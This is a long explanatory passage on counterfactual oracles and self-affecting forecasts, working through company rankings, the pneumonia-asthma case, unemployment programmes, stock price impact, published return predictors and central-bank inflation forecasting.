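Some decisions depend only on how the options rank. A buyer choosing among companies may need to know only which will earn the most, and forecasts that are wrong about every profit may still rank the companies correctly. In the 26-company experiment, publishing the unread-world answer raised each profit by 30%. All the forecasts were too low by the same proportion, so the company with the highest forecast still earned the most.

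The same forecasts could mislead a buyer who cares about the level of profit. Company number 20 has a forecast profit of 6 but earns 7.8 once the public reads the forecast. Someone who would buy the company for any profit above 7 would wrongly turn it down.

A ranking becomes unreliable when people react differently to different names. In an invented example, companies A, B and C have expected profits of 23, 22 and 21 if the oracle names none of them. Being named raises A's or C's profit by 10 by attracting customers, but lowers B's by 10 by provoking its rivals into a price war.

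Suppose a buyer can afford only B or C and asks which will earn more. In the unread world, B earns 22 and C earns 21, so the counterfactual oracle names B. Naming B reduces its earnings to 12, while C would still earn 21. If the oracle had named C, C would have earned 31. The buyer ends up with the worse company even though both forecasts were right about the unread world.

Armstrong and O'Rourke call a question "top answer preserving" if the answer that would be best when the oracle stays silent is also the best one to give. On such questions, an oracle whose answers are always read would give the same answer as a counterfactual one. The question about all three companies has this property, because A leads with 23 when the oracle is silent and would still lead, with 33, if named. The question loses this property if A is removed from the list. A buyer who knows that naming a company raises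 or lowers its profit by at most g can trust the top answer if its lead is more than 2g. Here 2g is 20, and without A, B leads C by only 1, so this test doesn't justify trusting B.

When the goal is to choose which company to rescue, the one with the highest risk of bankruptcy isn't necessarily the one that a rescue would help most. If a rescue would cut one company's risk from 0.6 to 0.5 and another's from 0.4 to 0.1, the second is the better one to rescue, but even a perfectly accurate ranking by unread risk would put the first ahead.

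### Why asthma seemed to protect pneumonia patients

In the companies example, the answer misleads because of how readers react to it. An unread-world answer can also mislead because of what people do when they haven't read it. The best-known case is from medicine, and *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes it first-hand.

In the mid-1990s, a large American project tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. Hospitals would admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home, which is cheaper and, for low-risk patients, safer. Neural networks gave the most accurate predictions. On one dataset, they had an 86% chance of assigning a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor, compared with 77% for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method.

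The project also tried a system that learns readable rules, and one of its rules was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real, because doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia dangerous and usually sent these patients straight to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that fewer of them died than among pneumonia patients in general. A hospital that followed the scores would have sent them home, where their risk was much higher.

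This never happened because the researchers chose not to use the networks. They could have fixed the asthma error, for example by removing asthma from the data, but they couldn't inspect the networks for similar errors, such as a lower predicted risk for pregnant women who had also received aggressive treatment. They used logistic regression instead. It had the same asthma error, but they could correct it by changing one number. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer, readable type of model on records of 14,199 pneumonia patients from the project and found the asthma pattern again. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk, and they suspect the same cause.

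Erasure would not have prevented the problem, because it recreates the conditions under which the hospital records were made, when no doctor had seen a score. If the machine hides the oracle's answer, doctors notice the asthma, admit the patient to intensive care and usually save them. The oracle therefore correctly predicts a low risk of death in the unread world.

Some invented numbers show the size of the danger. Suppose that an asthmatic patient with pneumonia has a 5% risk of dying in intensive care and a 25% risk at home, and that doctors left to themselves admit 95% of these patients. The unread-world answer is

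0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 25% = 6%.

A doctor who reads "6%" and sends the patient home raises that patient's risk of death to 25%. The oracle's training would not reveal this, because it scores only the answers that the machine erases. In those cases, doctors still admit the patients, about 6% of them die, and the oracle scores well. The extra deaths occur only among patients whose doctors read the answer. An ordinary model's predictions would at least start to look wrong if the hospital checked them against all its patients.

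Readers can make the opposite mistake with patients who look likely to die. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of research on predictions that affect their own outcomes, gives the example of a model whose prediction of death leads doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, which causes the death. A counterfactual oracle wouldn't be rewarded for causing deaths this way. But if doctors already tended to withdraw treatment from such patients, its answer would include the resulting deaths, and a reader could easily take the high predicted risk as proof that treatment was hopeless.

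### Forecasting the outcome of each action

Zezulka and Genin (2025), in *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*, trace these mistakes to an ambiguity. "This patient is high risk" can mean at least two things when you have to act on it: that the patient is likely to die unless you act, or likely to die whatever you do. "Low risk" has two matching readings. The four readings differ in the patient's risk under each choice.

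| Reading | Risk if you don't act | Risk if you act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High risk unless you act | High | Low |
| High risk whatever you do | High | High |
| Low risk unless you act | Low | High |
| Low risk whatever you do | Low | Low |

An ordinary statistical forecast means that a patient is high or low risk "if you proceed as usual". This is useful to a gambler or an insurer, but not to a doctor deciding how to proceed. An unread-world answer has much the same meaning, with "as usual" replaced by "as you would have done without this answer".

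In symbols, let Y₁ be the outcome if somebody acts and Y₀ the outcome if nobody does. Let D be 1 if somebody acts and 0 otherwise. A standard forecast estimates

Y = Y₁ · D + Y₀ · (1 − D),

which mixes the two outcomes in proportions set by past habits. For asthmatic patients, D was nearly always 1, so the forecast was close to Y₁, the risk with intensive care. Doctors deciding whom to send home needed Y₀.

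The same mixture can invalidate the bankruptcy calculation, which assumed that nobody would attempt a rescue in the unread world. Suppose instead that an accountant has an even chance of spotting the trouble and arranging the rescue without the oracle's help. The risk is 0.6 without a rescue and 0.1 with one, so the unread-world answer is 0.35, just below the threshold of 0.36. If the owner therefore tells the accountant not to arrange a rescue, the risk rises from 0.35 to 0.6.

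Zezulka and Genin conclude that forecasters should report Y₀ and Y₁ separately. These are action-conditional forecasts, which predict what happens if someone takes a stated action. A doctor who sees "25% at home, 5% in intensive care" can tell that the patient isn't safe to send home. Getting these forecasts from a counterfactual oracle requires some control over what people do after an erasure.

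They reject self-consistent forecasts, which stay accurate after people act on them, for this purpose. If doctors treat patients more intensively as the predicted risk rises, predicting a high risk for asthmatics leads to good care and few deaths, while predicting a low risk leads to poor care and many deaths. The self-consistent forecast lies somewhere in between and leads to middling care and results. It would come true, but more patients would die than if the forecaster had exaggerated the danger.

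### The unemployment case

Their other main example is public employment offices, which use algorithms to predict who will stay unemployed for a long time. In Flanders, caseworkers use the scores to contact the people at highest risk first. The Austrian employment service planned to group people by whether their job prospects were good, middling or bad, and to concentrate its support on the middle group. Supporters of the plan argued that expensive programmes would do little for people with very good or very bad prospects.

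A high score is compatible with both the Austrian interpretation, that a person is likely to stay unemployed whatever the office does, and the Flemish one, that they are likely to stay unemployed unless it acts. If an office has rarely offered good training to a certain group, the group's high scores mostly predict what happens without training. Denying them training because of those scores would keep their unemployment high and make the forecast look correct. Zezulka and Genin consider this more insidious than the asthma error. Unexpected deaths would alert a hospital, but an office whose clients stay unemployed, as predicted, may conclude that nothing could have been done.

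An earlier study, *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions to the Fair Distribution of Social Goods* (Zezulka and Genin, 2024), used Swiss records from 2003 to estimate how each available programme would affect each person's risk of long-term unemployment. Vocational training and computer courses each reduced that risk by about 11 percentage points on average, while job search and employment programmes increased it by two to three points. The study then simulated both policies on 32,148 people, placing each person in the most effective programme that still had room.

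| | Highest risk first | Middle risk first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Long-term unemployment, existing places | 38.6% | 38.6% |
| Gap between women and men, existing places | 3.2 points | 3.4 points |
| Long-term unemployment, five times the places | 34.6% | 34.6% |
| Gap between women and men, five times the places | 0.9 points | 1.2 points |

In the original records, the gap between women and men was 3.9 points. Putting the middle group first did not improve efficiency, so the results did not support the main argument for the Austrian plan. Matching people to programmes mattered more than the order of the queue. Assigning people to the programme most effective for them, rather than to a random one, lowered long-term unemployment by about 1.5 points with existing places and 3.7 points with five times as many. A risk score can't provide this benefit because it contains no information about which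 programme works for whom.

These are simulations, and they assume that the records include everything that influenced both the caseworkers' choices and people's chances of finding work. They also assume that a programme works equally well after it expands fivefold. This second assumption could be wrong if the programme's graduates mainly take jobs that other unemployed people would have got.

Zezulka and Genin's case for action-conditional forecasts is partly political. In their 2025 paper, Harry thinks that training would be wasted on an unemployed man called Wallace, and Doris thinks that it would help him. If they learn only that Wallace has a 70% risk of long-term unemployment, each can cite the number to support their own view. If they learn that the risk is 70% without training and 40% with it, Harry has a reason to agree with Doris, even though he cares about efficiency and she cares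 about helping the worst off. If the risk is 70% without training and 67% with it, Doris can see that she will struggle to justify training him. An algorithm that only recommended whom to train would have to build in one side's values, and the other side would have no way to judge what they would give up by following the recommendation.

### Limits of action-conditional forecasts

The proposal assumes that publishing Y₀ and Y₁ affects which action people choose but not the outcome of each action. Zezulka and Genin mention two ways this assumption could fail in a hospital. Doctors might become complacent after learning that a patient is predicted to do well in intensive care, or a patient might overhear a frightening forecast and respond less well to treatment. They think both are usually avoidable when the person who decides doesn't provide the treatment, and when the forecasts stay private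 or are communicated carefully.

Those conditions suit decisions about individual patients and jobseekers, the setting Zezulka and Genin have in mind. The conditions are much harder to meet for a public forecast. If a newspaper prints that a company has a 60% risk of bankruptcy without a rescue and a 10% risk with one, lenders may withdraw their money before anyone decides on the rescue. Both numbers would then be out of date. Splitting a forecast by action removes the ambiguity about what the reader does, but publishing the forecast can still change the outcome.

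Effects are also harder to estimate than risks. A forecaster needs data on similar people who did and didn't receive the treatment, preferably with the treatment assigned at random, to learn both Y₀ and Y₁. *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (Sharma and Wilder, 2024) used five randomized trials to test whether scarce help does more good when it goes to the people with the worst expected outcomes if untreated or to those with the largest expected benefit. The trials covered grants to very poor families in India, job training, smaller school classes, acupuncture for headaches and liquorice for sore throats after surgery.

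In most trials, people at higher risk seemed to benefit somewhat more, but the estimates were very uncertain, and in the job training trial risk and benefit were essentially unrelated. Choosing people by risk tended to do better than choosing at random, but the difference was never statistically clear. When Sharma and Wilder simulated very good estimates of benefit, by giving the model information about people's actual outcomes, choosing by benefit clearly did best in all five trials. With only the information a real decision-maker would have, it clearly did best in just one, the trial of smaller classes.

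Zezulka and Genin cite this study as evidence that forecasting the effects of actions usually works better than forecasting risk. The results support that for forecasters who can estimate effects well, but most of these trials didn't allow good estimates. An organisation with little data may reasonably forecast risk instead.

But the risk scores in Sharma and Wilder's comparison came from the trials' control groups, who hadn't received the treatment. The scores were estimates of Y₀, so they couldn't make a group look safe merely because it usually got help. An unread-world answer can make a group look safe for that reason, and a hospital that used it to rank pneumonia patients by risk would still put the asthmatics near the bottom.

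## Markets: trading on a price forecast and publishing it

People set a share's price by trading it, so anyone who trades on a forecast of that price can change it. The size of the change depends on how much they trade and how many others have read the forecast.

Suppose a share costs $100 on Monday morning, and a counterfactual oracle forecasts that it will rise 3% this week. The expected price on Friday is $103 if nobody sees the forecast.

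A small trader who buys $10,000 of the share and tells nobody can treat the answer like a weather forecast. If people trade $100 million of the share on a normal day, this purchase barely affects the price, which moves almost as it would have if nobody had read the answer. The trader can expect to make about $300 before fees. But if the share's daily volatility (the standard deviation of its daily price changes) is 2%, the price still has about a one in four chance of ending the week below $100.

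### How a large fund uses up its own gain

A fund that wants to buy $25 million of the share can't get it all for $100. It first buys from the people offering the lowest prices, then has to pay more to find other sellers, and traders who notice the steady buying raise their prices too. The resulting change is the order's price impact. Funds usually split a large order into many small ones, but together these still move the price. On average, the impact follows a square-root law:

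impact = Y × volatility × √(order size / daily volume).

Researchers estimate the constant Y from trading records, and it is usually close to 1. With Y = 1 and a daily volatility of 2%, an order of 1% of daily volume moves the price by 2% × 0.1 = 0.2%. An order of 25% of daily volume moves it by 2% × 0.5 = 1%, so an order 25 times as large has only five times the impact.

The square-root law of price impact has held up well in recent tests. In *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, Sato and Kanazawa (2024) used nearly eight years of Tokyo Stock Exchange records that identify individual trading accounts. They estimated the exponent for each frequently traded stock, separately before and after a change to the exchange's system. An exact square root has an exponent of 0.5, and the 2,299 estimates averaged 0.489. Simulated prices that followed an exact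 square-root law also gave an average of 0.489, so the estimation method probably caused the shortfall.

The value of Y is less certain. In the Tokyo data it averaged 0.84 across stocks but 1.50 across individual traders. *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (Vasaikar, 2026) estimates 0.69 for Apple shares and cites a usual range of 0.5 to 1. The Apple records don't identify traders, so Vasaikar had to treat each run of mostly buying or mostly selling as one order. This can merge several people's orders and make Y look too large, and correcting for this halves the estimate to 0.34. A value of 1 is therefore reasonable for rough calculations but could be wrong by a factor of two or three.

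To see what the impact costs the fund, suppose the company will announce good results on Friday that bring the price to $103 however much the fund has bought. Write q for the order size divided by daily volume and σ for the volatility. If the price climbs along the square-root curve as the fund buys, the fund pays an average of

(1/q) ∫₀^q Yσ√x dx = (2/3) Yσ√q

above the starting price, which is two-thirds of the final impact.

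| Order | Share of daily volume | Price impact | Average gain | Profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $10,000 | 0.01% | 0.02% | 2.99% | $299 |
| $1 million | 1% | 0.2% | 2.87% | $28,700 |
| $25 million | 25% | 1% | 2.33% | $583,000 |
| $100 million | 100% | 2% | 1.67% | $1.67 million |
| $225 million | 225% | 3% | 1% | $2.25 million |
| $506 million | 506% | 4.5% | 0 | 0 |

The fund makes the most money if it stops buying when the price reaches $103, which happens at

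q = (forecast gain / Yσ)² = (3/2)² = 2.25 days' volume.

After that, it pays more for each extra share than the share will be worth on Friday. By about five days' volume, these losses have cancelled the whole profit. The last two rows are rough, since few orders are larger than a full day's trading. Because of the square, uncertainty about Y matters a lot. The best order is one day's volume if Y is 1.5 and nine days' volume if Y is 0.5.

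The table leaves out the cost of selling. If the fund sells on Friday, and selling lowers the price as much as buying raised it, the best order falls to about $56 million and the profit to about $560,000.

In every row of the table, the share reaches $103 on Friday, so the gap is zero and the forecast is exactly right. It still becomes less valuable as the order grows, because the fund pays more to act on it. Other buyers can also use up the gain, as in a scenario by the AI safety researchers Rubi and Johannes in which two firms' oracles forecast the same price.

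### When everyone reads the forecast

If the oracle's owner publishes the forecast and traders trust it, the price jumps to about $103 almost at once, without anyone having to buy $225 million of shares. People who expect a share to be worth $103 on Friday won't sell it for $101 on Monday, so the cheap offers disappear. Someone who reads the forecast an hour later has to pay about $103 and probably won't profit from it.

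Company news can move prices before ordinary readers can trade, but a late reader can still gain something when other traders are slow to react. Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023), in *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, asked the language model GPT-4 whether headlines were good or bad for the companies they mentioned. For overnight news, portfolios based on its answers matched the direction of the first price reaction on 93% of days. That reaction came too early for ordinary readers to profit from, but prices kept drifting in the same direction for another day or two, especially for small companies and after bad news. Buying the shares with good news and betting against those with bad news earned an average of 0.34% a day before trading costs, though only traders with very low costs could have kept much of it.

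Whether the published forecast stays true depends on its wording. "The price will be $103 on Friday" is still true after the jump, but "the price will rise 3% from where it is now" is not. Suppose traders immediately raise the price by whatever rise o the oracle forecasts. The rise still to come is then

r(o) = 3% − o.

Publishing a forecast of a 3% rise leaves no further rise. Publishing a forecast of a 1.5% rise leaves a further rise of 1.5%, so that forecast is self-consistent, but only while traders ignore an obvious profit. Once they buy to collect that profit too, the remaining rise disappears.

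In this example, Friday's announcement ties the price to the company's results. Without it, the price would depend mostly on what traders believe. If they trust the oracle completely, a forecast of $110 could keep the price near $110 until disappointing results arrive months later. The response function then has a slope close to 1, and almost any forecast can come true for a while.

If a forecast doesn't include a price, later readers may still have a reason to buy after the market has reacted to it. Suppose the investor Warren Buffett buys a share at $30, and news of his purchase raises the price to $33. Other people can reasonably buy at $33, since he probably expected a rise of more than 10%. An oracle that publishes its expected price removes this reason, because traders know to stop buying when the share reaches that price.

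### Which share is the most undervalued?

The answer to Armstrong's question can become false once people read it. Suppose shares in companies A and B both cost $50, but A's are worth $60 and B's are worth $57. A counterfactual oracle names A as the most undervalued. If only one small trader reads the answer, it stays true and the trader can profit from it. If everyone reads it, traders bid A's price up to $60, and B becomes the most undervalued share.

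Naming B wouldn't help, because A would then still be the most undervalued. Whichever company the oracle names, the answer becomes false soon after people read it, so no self-consistent answer exists. The question "What will company A earn next year?" has less of this problem, because buying a company's shares usually has little effect on its sales.

The oracle could still learn to answer the question through erasure. Alice would need to define "undervalued" so that a program can score the answer, for example as the share with the highest return over the next year.

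After publication, readers can no longer make money from the information, but it is still useful. Publishing it moves A's price closer to what A is worth, which helps the company if it wants to raise money by selling new shares. The more accurate price also helps anyone who uses prices to judge the economy, including a central bank.

### Why prices can't reveal everything

If prices always included all available information, the oracle's forecast could never beat the market. In *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980), Grossman and Stiglitz argue that prices can't do this when information is costly. Someone who pays to investigate a company has to earn the money back by trading. If the price already revealed everything the investigation would find, nobody would have a reason to investigate, and the information would never get into the price.

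Their model has a risky asset with return

u = θ + ε.

Traders can pay c to learn θ, the part of an asset's return that can be known in advance, but nobody can foresee the rest, ε. Informed traders buy more when θ is high, which raises the price, so uninformed traders can learn something about θ from the price. They can't learn it exactly, because the asset's supply also varies randomly, and a high price may just mean that few units are for sale. Grossman and Stiglitz call this random variation in supply "noise".

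As more traders pay for information, being informed becomes less profitable, because the price reveals more of θ for free and fewer uninformed traders remain to trade against. Traders keep switching until the informed and uninformed do equally well after subtracting the cost of information. Without noise, the market would have no stable outcome. The price would reveal θ perfectly, so nobody would pay to learn it, but if nobody knew θ, one trader could profit by paying.

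When some traders pay and others don't, the share of the variation in θ that the price reveals is

1 − (e^(2ac) − 1)/n,

where a measures how strongly traders dislike risk and n is the variance of θ divided by the variance of ε. If n = 1 and ac = 0.05, the price reveals about 89% of the variation. Halving the cost raises this to about 95%. Surprisingly, the amount of noise doesn't appear in the formula. Extra noise hides the informed traders' knowledge and makes it more profitable, so more people pay for it until the price is as informative as before.

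When traders pay to use a private oracle, its fee plays the role of c. As the fee falls, more traders subscribe, the market price reflects more of the answer, and each subscriber gains less. A free public oracle could put its whole answer into the market price, because its owner doesn't need to earn money by trading. But it could also make it unprofitable for analysts to research companies, and if they stopped, the oracle would have fewer facts to work from.

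### What happened to predictors after publication

Finance journals have published many patterns that predict which shares will do well, and anyone who reads them can trade on them. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, tracked 97 of these patterns from 80 studies, using data up to 2013. One is momentum, in which shares that have recently done well tend to keep doing well. For most patterns, they simulated buying the fifth of shares with the highest predicted returns and betting against the fifth with the lowest. In the original studies' data, this strategy earned an average of 0.58% a month.

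A predictor can fail in new data for two reasons. The original researchers may have overfit, finding a coincidence by searching through many possible patterns. Or the pattern may be real, but traders who learn about it buy the promising shares and raise their prices, which lowers the returns that remain. McLean and Pontiff separated these causes by using the delay between the end of the original data and the study's publication in a journal. During those years, overfitting already lowers returns, but few traders have read the study.

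| Period | Average length | Change in monthly return | Fall from original return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original data | 323 months | none | none |
| Afterwards, before publication | 56 months | −0.150 points | 26% |
| After publication | 156 months | −0.337 points | 58% |

Overfitting explains at most the 26% fall in returns before publication, because some traders hear about a result early and may have caused part of that fall. McLean and Pontiff therefore attribute at least the further fall of 32 percentage points after publication to people trading on the published research.

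Trading also became cheaper over the decades, which could have shrunk these profits even if nobody read journals. To account for this, McLean and Pontiff compared each predictor with the average of all predictors in the same month, and returns after publication were still 53% lower. They also found that trading in the relevant shares increased after publication, as did bets against the shares with poor predicted returns. Returns fell less for predictors that relied on shares that are risky or expensive to trade. Traders who read about a pattern would exploit it less in such shares, so one would expect this result if reading caused much of the fall.

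Returns are even lower in recent data. *What Useful Alphas?* (Chen and Welch, 2026) examined about 200 published predictors. The median one earned 0.48% a month up to 2005. From 2006 on, it earned 0.19%, or 0.07% without the smallest companies, before trading costs. With those companies excluded, the results after 2005 varied little more than they would by luck alone. The best strategy's return fell from 0.66% a month to about 0.06% after correcting for luck.

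Chen and Welch conclude that the original patterns were real but that investors' trading has since eliminated them. Their comparison uses calendar dates rather than publication dates, so it can't separate the effect of investors reading the research from the effect of faster and cheaper trading. *Return-Decay Residuals and Tail-Risk Forecasting* (2025) points out that a decline in returns doesn't by itself show that many people are using the same strategy.

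### A challenge from patterns nobody published

The most serious challenge to McLean and Pontiff's explanation is *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?* by Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022). They had a computer generate about 29,000 simple accounting ratios, with no theory behind them, and selected those that had predicted returns in the same years that published studies had used. After those years, the published predictors kept 53% of their original returns and the computer-generated ones 51%. If publication caused much of the decline, the published predictors would probably have declined more than the computer-generated ones.

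This could mean that overfitting explains more than McLean and Pontiff thought, but another result in the same paper suggests otherwise. Chen and colleagues also picked the 20 types of accounting figure that had best predicted returns from 1963 to 1980. An overfitted pattern should weaken as soon as it is tested on new data, but the average return of strategies based on these figures did not fall from 1981 to 2004. After 2004, it fell to about 40% of its original level. Overfitting alone can't easily explain a decline that began 24 years after the selection period ended.

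Trading could explain the decline in returns. The computer had found many of the patterns that academics later published, including the poor returns of companies that invest heavily. Investors could have learned of these patterns from the papers, found them independently or exploited them more as trading got cheaper. The evidence that trading reduces the returns from these patterns is therefore stronger than the evidence that traders learn about them from journals.

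Scoring an oracle on erased answers would reveal overfitting but not the effect of trading on the answer. An oracle whose forecasts relied on a coincidence would score badly on erased answers, while one that relied on a real pattern would keep scoring well, even if traders eliminated the profit whenever they read its answer.

### Do forecasts from language models lose their value?

Lopez-Lira and Tang's theoretical model implies that their strategy of trading on news headlines should earn less as more investors use language models, and the strategy's Sharpe ratio did fall sharply. The Sharpe ratio is a strategy's average return above that of a safe investment, divided by the standard deviation of its returns.

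| Period | Sharpe ratio |
| --- | --- |
| October to December 2021 | 6.54 |
| 2022 | 3.68 |
| 2023 | 2.33 |
| January to May 2024 | 1.22 |

Overfitting is an unlikely cause, because they didn't train GPT-4 on share returns and used only headlines from after its training data ended. They describe the link to adoption as only suggestive, and the largest drop, from 6.54 to 3.68, came almost entirely before OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public at the end of November 2022. Growing use may have contributed to the later falls.

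More recent results are mixed. *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (2026) reports that language models can beat the market, but that simple conversational prompts produce only weak signals. In *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (2026), the scores of three leading models fell by roughly 15 to 45 points between the first and third test periods. In the last period, all three did worse than a simple momentum rule. Competition from other users or a change in market conditions could have caused this, and the scores alone don't show which.

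The same paper criticizes the models for forecasting price changes that are too small, typically about 40% of the actual change, but expected values should usually be smaller than outcomes. If a share is equally likely to rise 5% or fall 4%, the correct expected change is a rise of 0.5%, which is much smaller than either outcome. The models more clearly erred by predicting gains too often, in about 70% of cases when only 51% of the shares rose.

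Chen and Pu (2026), in *Autonomous Market Intelligence*, found that an AI could still pick winning shares long after language models had become popular. Before the market opened each day from April 2025 to January 2026, they had a model search the web and rate about 1,000 of the largest American companies, so it couldn't have known the outcomes. A portfolio of its 20 highest-rated shares, replaced every day, gained about 50%, compared with 26% for the market index. After adjustment for common sources of risk, the portfolio's extra return was 0.184% a day. The shares the model rated lowest did about as well as the market. Nine months is a short test, and it doesn't show whether the gain was shrinking as more people used such models.

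The square-root law gives a rough estimate of how much money could trade on these ratings. With Y = 1 and a daily volatility of 2%, an order of about 0.85% of a share's daily volume moves its price by 0.184%, as much as the average daily gain. For a share with $1 billion of daily trading, that order is about $8.5 million. A few funds that received the same ratings could use up the gain each morning, even if nobody published the ratings.

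## Economic policy: forecasts the policymaker will act on

A central bank has far more power over inflation than most traders have over a share price. When it raises its short-term interest rate, people borrow and spend less, and after a year or two prices rise more slowly. Because of this delay, the bank has to act on forecasts, and it wants forecasts of bad outcomes to turn out false.

Suppose inflation in two years would be 4% if the bank did nothing, and the bank's target is 2%. Even without reading the counterfactual oracle's answer, the bank would use its other information to lower inflation by one percentage point. The oracle therefore answers 3%, which is what inflation will be if nobody reads its answer. Forecasters could also give two other numbers for the same economy, depending on how much of the bank's response they count.

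| Forecast | Response already counted | What the bank still has to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4% | None | Remove two points in total |
| 3% (unread-world answer) | The one point it had planned | Remove one point more than planned |
| 2% | Everything needed to reach the target | The number gives no indication |

A bank that reads "3%" and is aiming for 2% should remove two points in total, because the forecast already includes the one point it would have removed without the oracle. The bank could easily subtract 2% from 3% and remove only one point, but then it would do only what it would have done anyway, and inflation would end at 3%. This mistake would be hard to spot afterwards because the forecast would come true.

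The bank can also err in the other direction. The 4% is a no-response projection, which assumes that nobody reacts to the problem. If the bank mistakes it for an unread-world answer, it lowers inflation by two points on top of the one point already planned, and inflation falls to 1%.

To use the answer properly, the bank has to know what it would have done without it, so it should write down its plan before reading. Even then, the oracle may not have predicted that plan with confidence. If it gave equal odds to the bank removing two points and removing none, its answer for the unread world would still be 3%, the average of 2% and 4%. The bank would need to do nothing more if it had already settled on removing two points, but would need to remove two if it had settled on removing none.

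### Steering by a forecast that includes the response

To be accurate, a forecaster whose inflation forecast will be read by the central bank has to allow for the bank's reaction. If everyone trusts the bank to hit its 2% target, the best forecast is 2%, whether inflation would have been 4% or 10% without the bank's action. But if the bank took the 2% forecast as a reason not to act, inflation would be 4% or 10%.

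Woodford (1994), in *Nonstandard Indicators for Monetary Policy*, shows that this circularity can leave the bank with no workable rule. In a slightly simplified notation, his model is

inflation above target = z − b + e,

where z is the underlying pressure on prices, b is the number of points the bank removes, and e is a surprise that nobody can foresee. The bank can't observe z. A private forecaster can, and publishes a forecast f of how far inflation will be above target. The bank responds in proportion, removing b = kf. An accurate forecaster allows for this, so

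f = z − kf, which gives f = z/(1 + k).

To cancel the pressure completely, the bank needs kf = z, and so k = 1 + k. No number satisfies this.

Suppose the pressure is two points. If the bank removes one point for each point forecast, the forecaster publishes 1, the bank removes 1, and inflation ends a point too high. The bank notices that the forecast is only half the pressure and doubles its response. The forecaster then publishes 0.67, a third of the pressure. The bank ought now to remove three points for each point forecast, but each increase in its response would shrink the forecast again. If the bank removes 99 points for each point forecast (k = 99), it gets within 0.02 points of its target, but a slip of 0.05 in the published forecast would then move inflation by about five points. Woodford objects that such a rule gives the forecaster extreme power over the economy.

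He compares the result with Grossman and Stiglitz's paradox about informative prices. Random changes in supply resolve that paradox, but the central bank's problem has no similar solution, because the forecaster has no reason to make a forecast less precise when it is useful only if published.

*Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy* (Bernanke and Woodford, 1997) extends the argument to a model in which prices adjust slowly and several kinds of shock hit the economy. In this model, if a central bank strictly targets private forecasts of inflation, there is typically no equilibrium in which people's expectations are consistent with what follows. Looser rules based on forecasts are prone to producing many such equilibria. A self-consistent inflation forecast, like a self-consistent forecast of a company's profits, may therefore not exist or may not be unique.

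Bernanke and Woodford conclude that the central bank has to rely on an explicit model of how the economy works. In the blog post *Bernanke and Woodford on Targeting the Forecast*, Woolsey (2011), an economist who favours using market forecasts, reports two ways they allow for this. The bank can use its own model to find the action that should bring inflation to target, and it can ask private forecasters about the shocks hitting the economy and feed their answers into the model. Woolsey replies that nobody has the true model, so the bank should give some weight to private forecasts that disagree with its own.

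A counterfactual oracle avoids Woodford's paradox. If the bank would do nothing without a forecast, the oracle predicts z for the case where its answer goes unread. When the bank reads the answer, it offsets exactly z and misses its target only by the surprise e. The oracle has no reason to revise its answer, because it isn't penalized when the bank's action keeps the forecast from coming true.

Bernanke and Woodford's conclusion still applies to the bank's next step. The answer gives the excess inflation but not the interest rate that would remove it. If the bank believes that each point it adds to its interest rate lowers inflation by half a point, it will raise the rate by four points to remove two points of inflation. If the true effect is a quarter of a point, inflation will fall by only one point.

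### Why a well-used indicator can look worthless

In the 1980s, officials at the Federal Reserve proposed watching commodity prices and the differences between interest rates for early signs of inflation. Economists tested whether these indicators improved inflation forecasts. Woodford argues that an indicator can fail such a test because the central bank is already using it well.

Suppose the bank can observe z directly and always removes b = z. Inflation then differs from the target only by e, which is unrelated to z. A regression, which estimates how much inflation typically rises with the indicator, will give a coefficient of zero. An adviser who concluded that the bank could ignore z would be seriously mistaken, because without the bank's response every movement in z would pass straight into inflation.

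If the bank removes a share c of the pressure, the coefficient is 1 − c, which is positive if the bank reacts too little and negative if it reacts too much. One could therefore read a zero as advice to carry on as before, but Woodford doubts that this is much use to a committee whose members change and may not know exactly how they have been responding.

The same test would be unfair to a counterfactual oracle. If the oracle forecast inflation of 1%, 3% and 5% on three occasions and the bank steered inflation to 2% each time, the published forecasts would show no relationship to the results. When the forecast was erased and the bank didn't respond to it, inflation would on average have matched the forecast. A central bank would have to use those erased forecasts to check whether its oracle was any good.

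### The Lucas critique

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that past statistical relationships do not reliably predict the effects of a new policy. People form expectations partly from how policymakers behave, so a new policy can change the behaviour that produced those relationships.

Woodford thinks this is a particular danger for indicators that reflect people's expectations. An indicator that responds directly to the causes of inflation should keep working after the bank begins to use it, but one that rises because investors expect inflation will stop rising if they trust the bank to prevent it.

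In one of his models, the difference between short-term and longer-term interest rates reveals a sudden rise in demand for money, which would push prices down. The bank can respond by supplying more money, which steadies prices but also weakens the signal. If the bank responds too strongly, people can start to expect inflation for no reason. Their expectation then moves interest rates in a way that leads the bank to create money, which causes the inflation they expected.

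Erasure doesn't fully protect an oracle from the Lucas critique. Suppose the public learns that the central bank has an excellent oracle. Workers who used to demand large pay rises as a precaution may stop, because they now trust that inflation will be about 2%. A jump in oil prices that once led to 4% inflation might then lead to 3%, even when the machine has hidden the answer. Erasure hides one answer, but people still know that the oracle exists, so scored examples from before it became famous could mislead it.

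### What official projections hold fixed

Official forecasters have to decide how much of the government's or central bank's own behaviour to include. *The empirical (ir)relevance of the interest rate assumption for central bank forecasts* (Knüppel and Schultefrankenfeld, 2013) describes three approaches to interest rates. The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which gives Congress nonpartisan budget estimates, handles tax and spending in a similar way in its baseline.

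| Projection | What it holds fixed | What users do with it | How to score it afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant rate | Today's interest rate | Judge whether rates need to change | Correct for any change in rates, then compare with the outcome |
| Market path | The rates that investors expect | Judge whether the bank disagrees with investors | Correct for any difference between expected and actual rates |
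| Bank's own path | Nothing about rates, since the bank forecasts its own decisions | Learn what the bank intends to do | Compare with the outcome directly |
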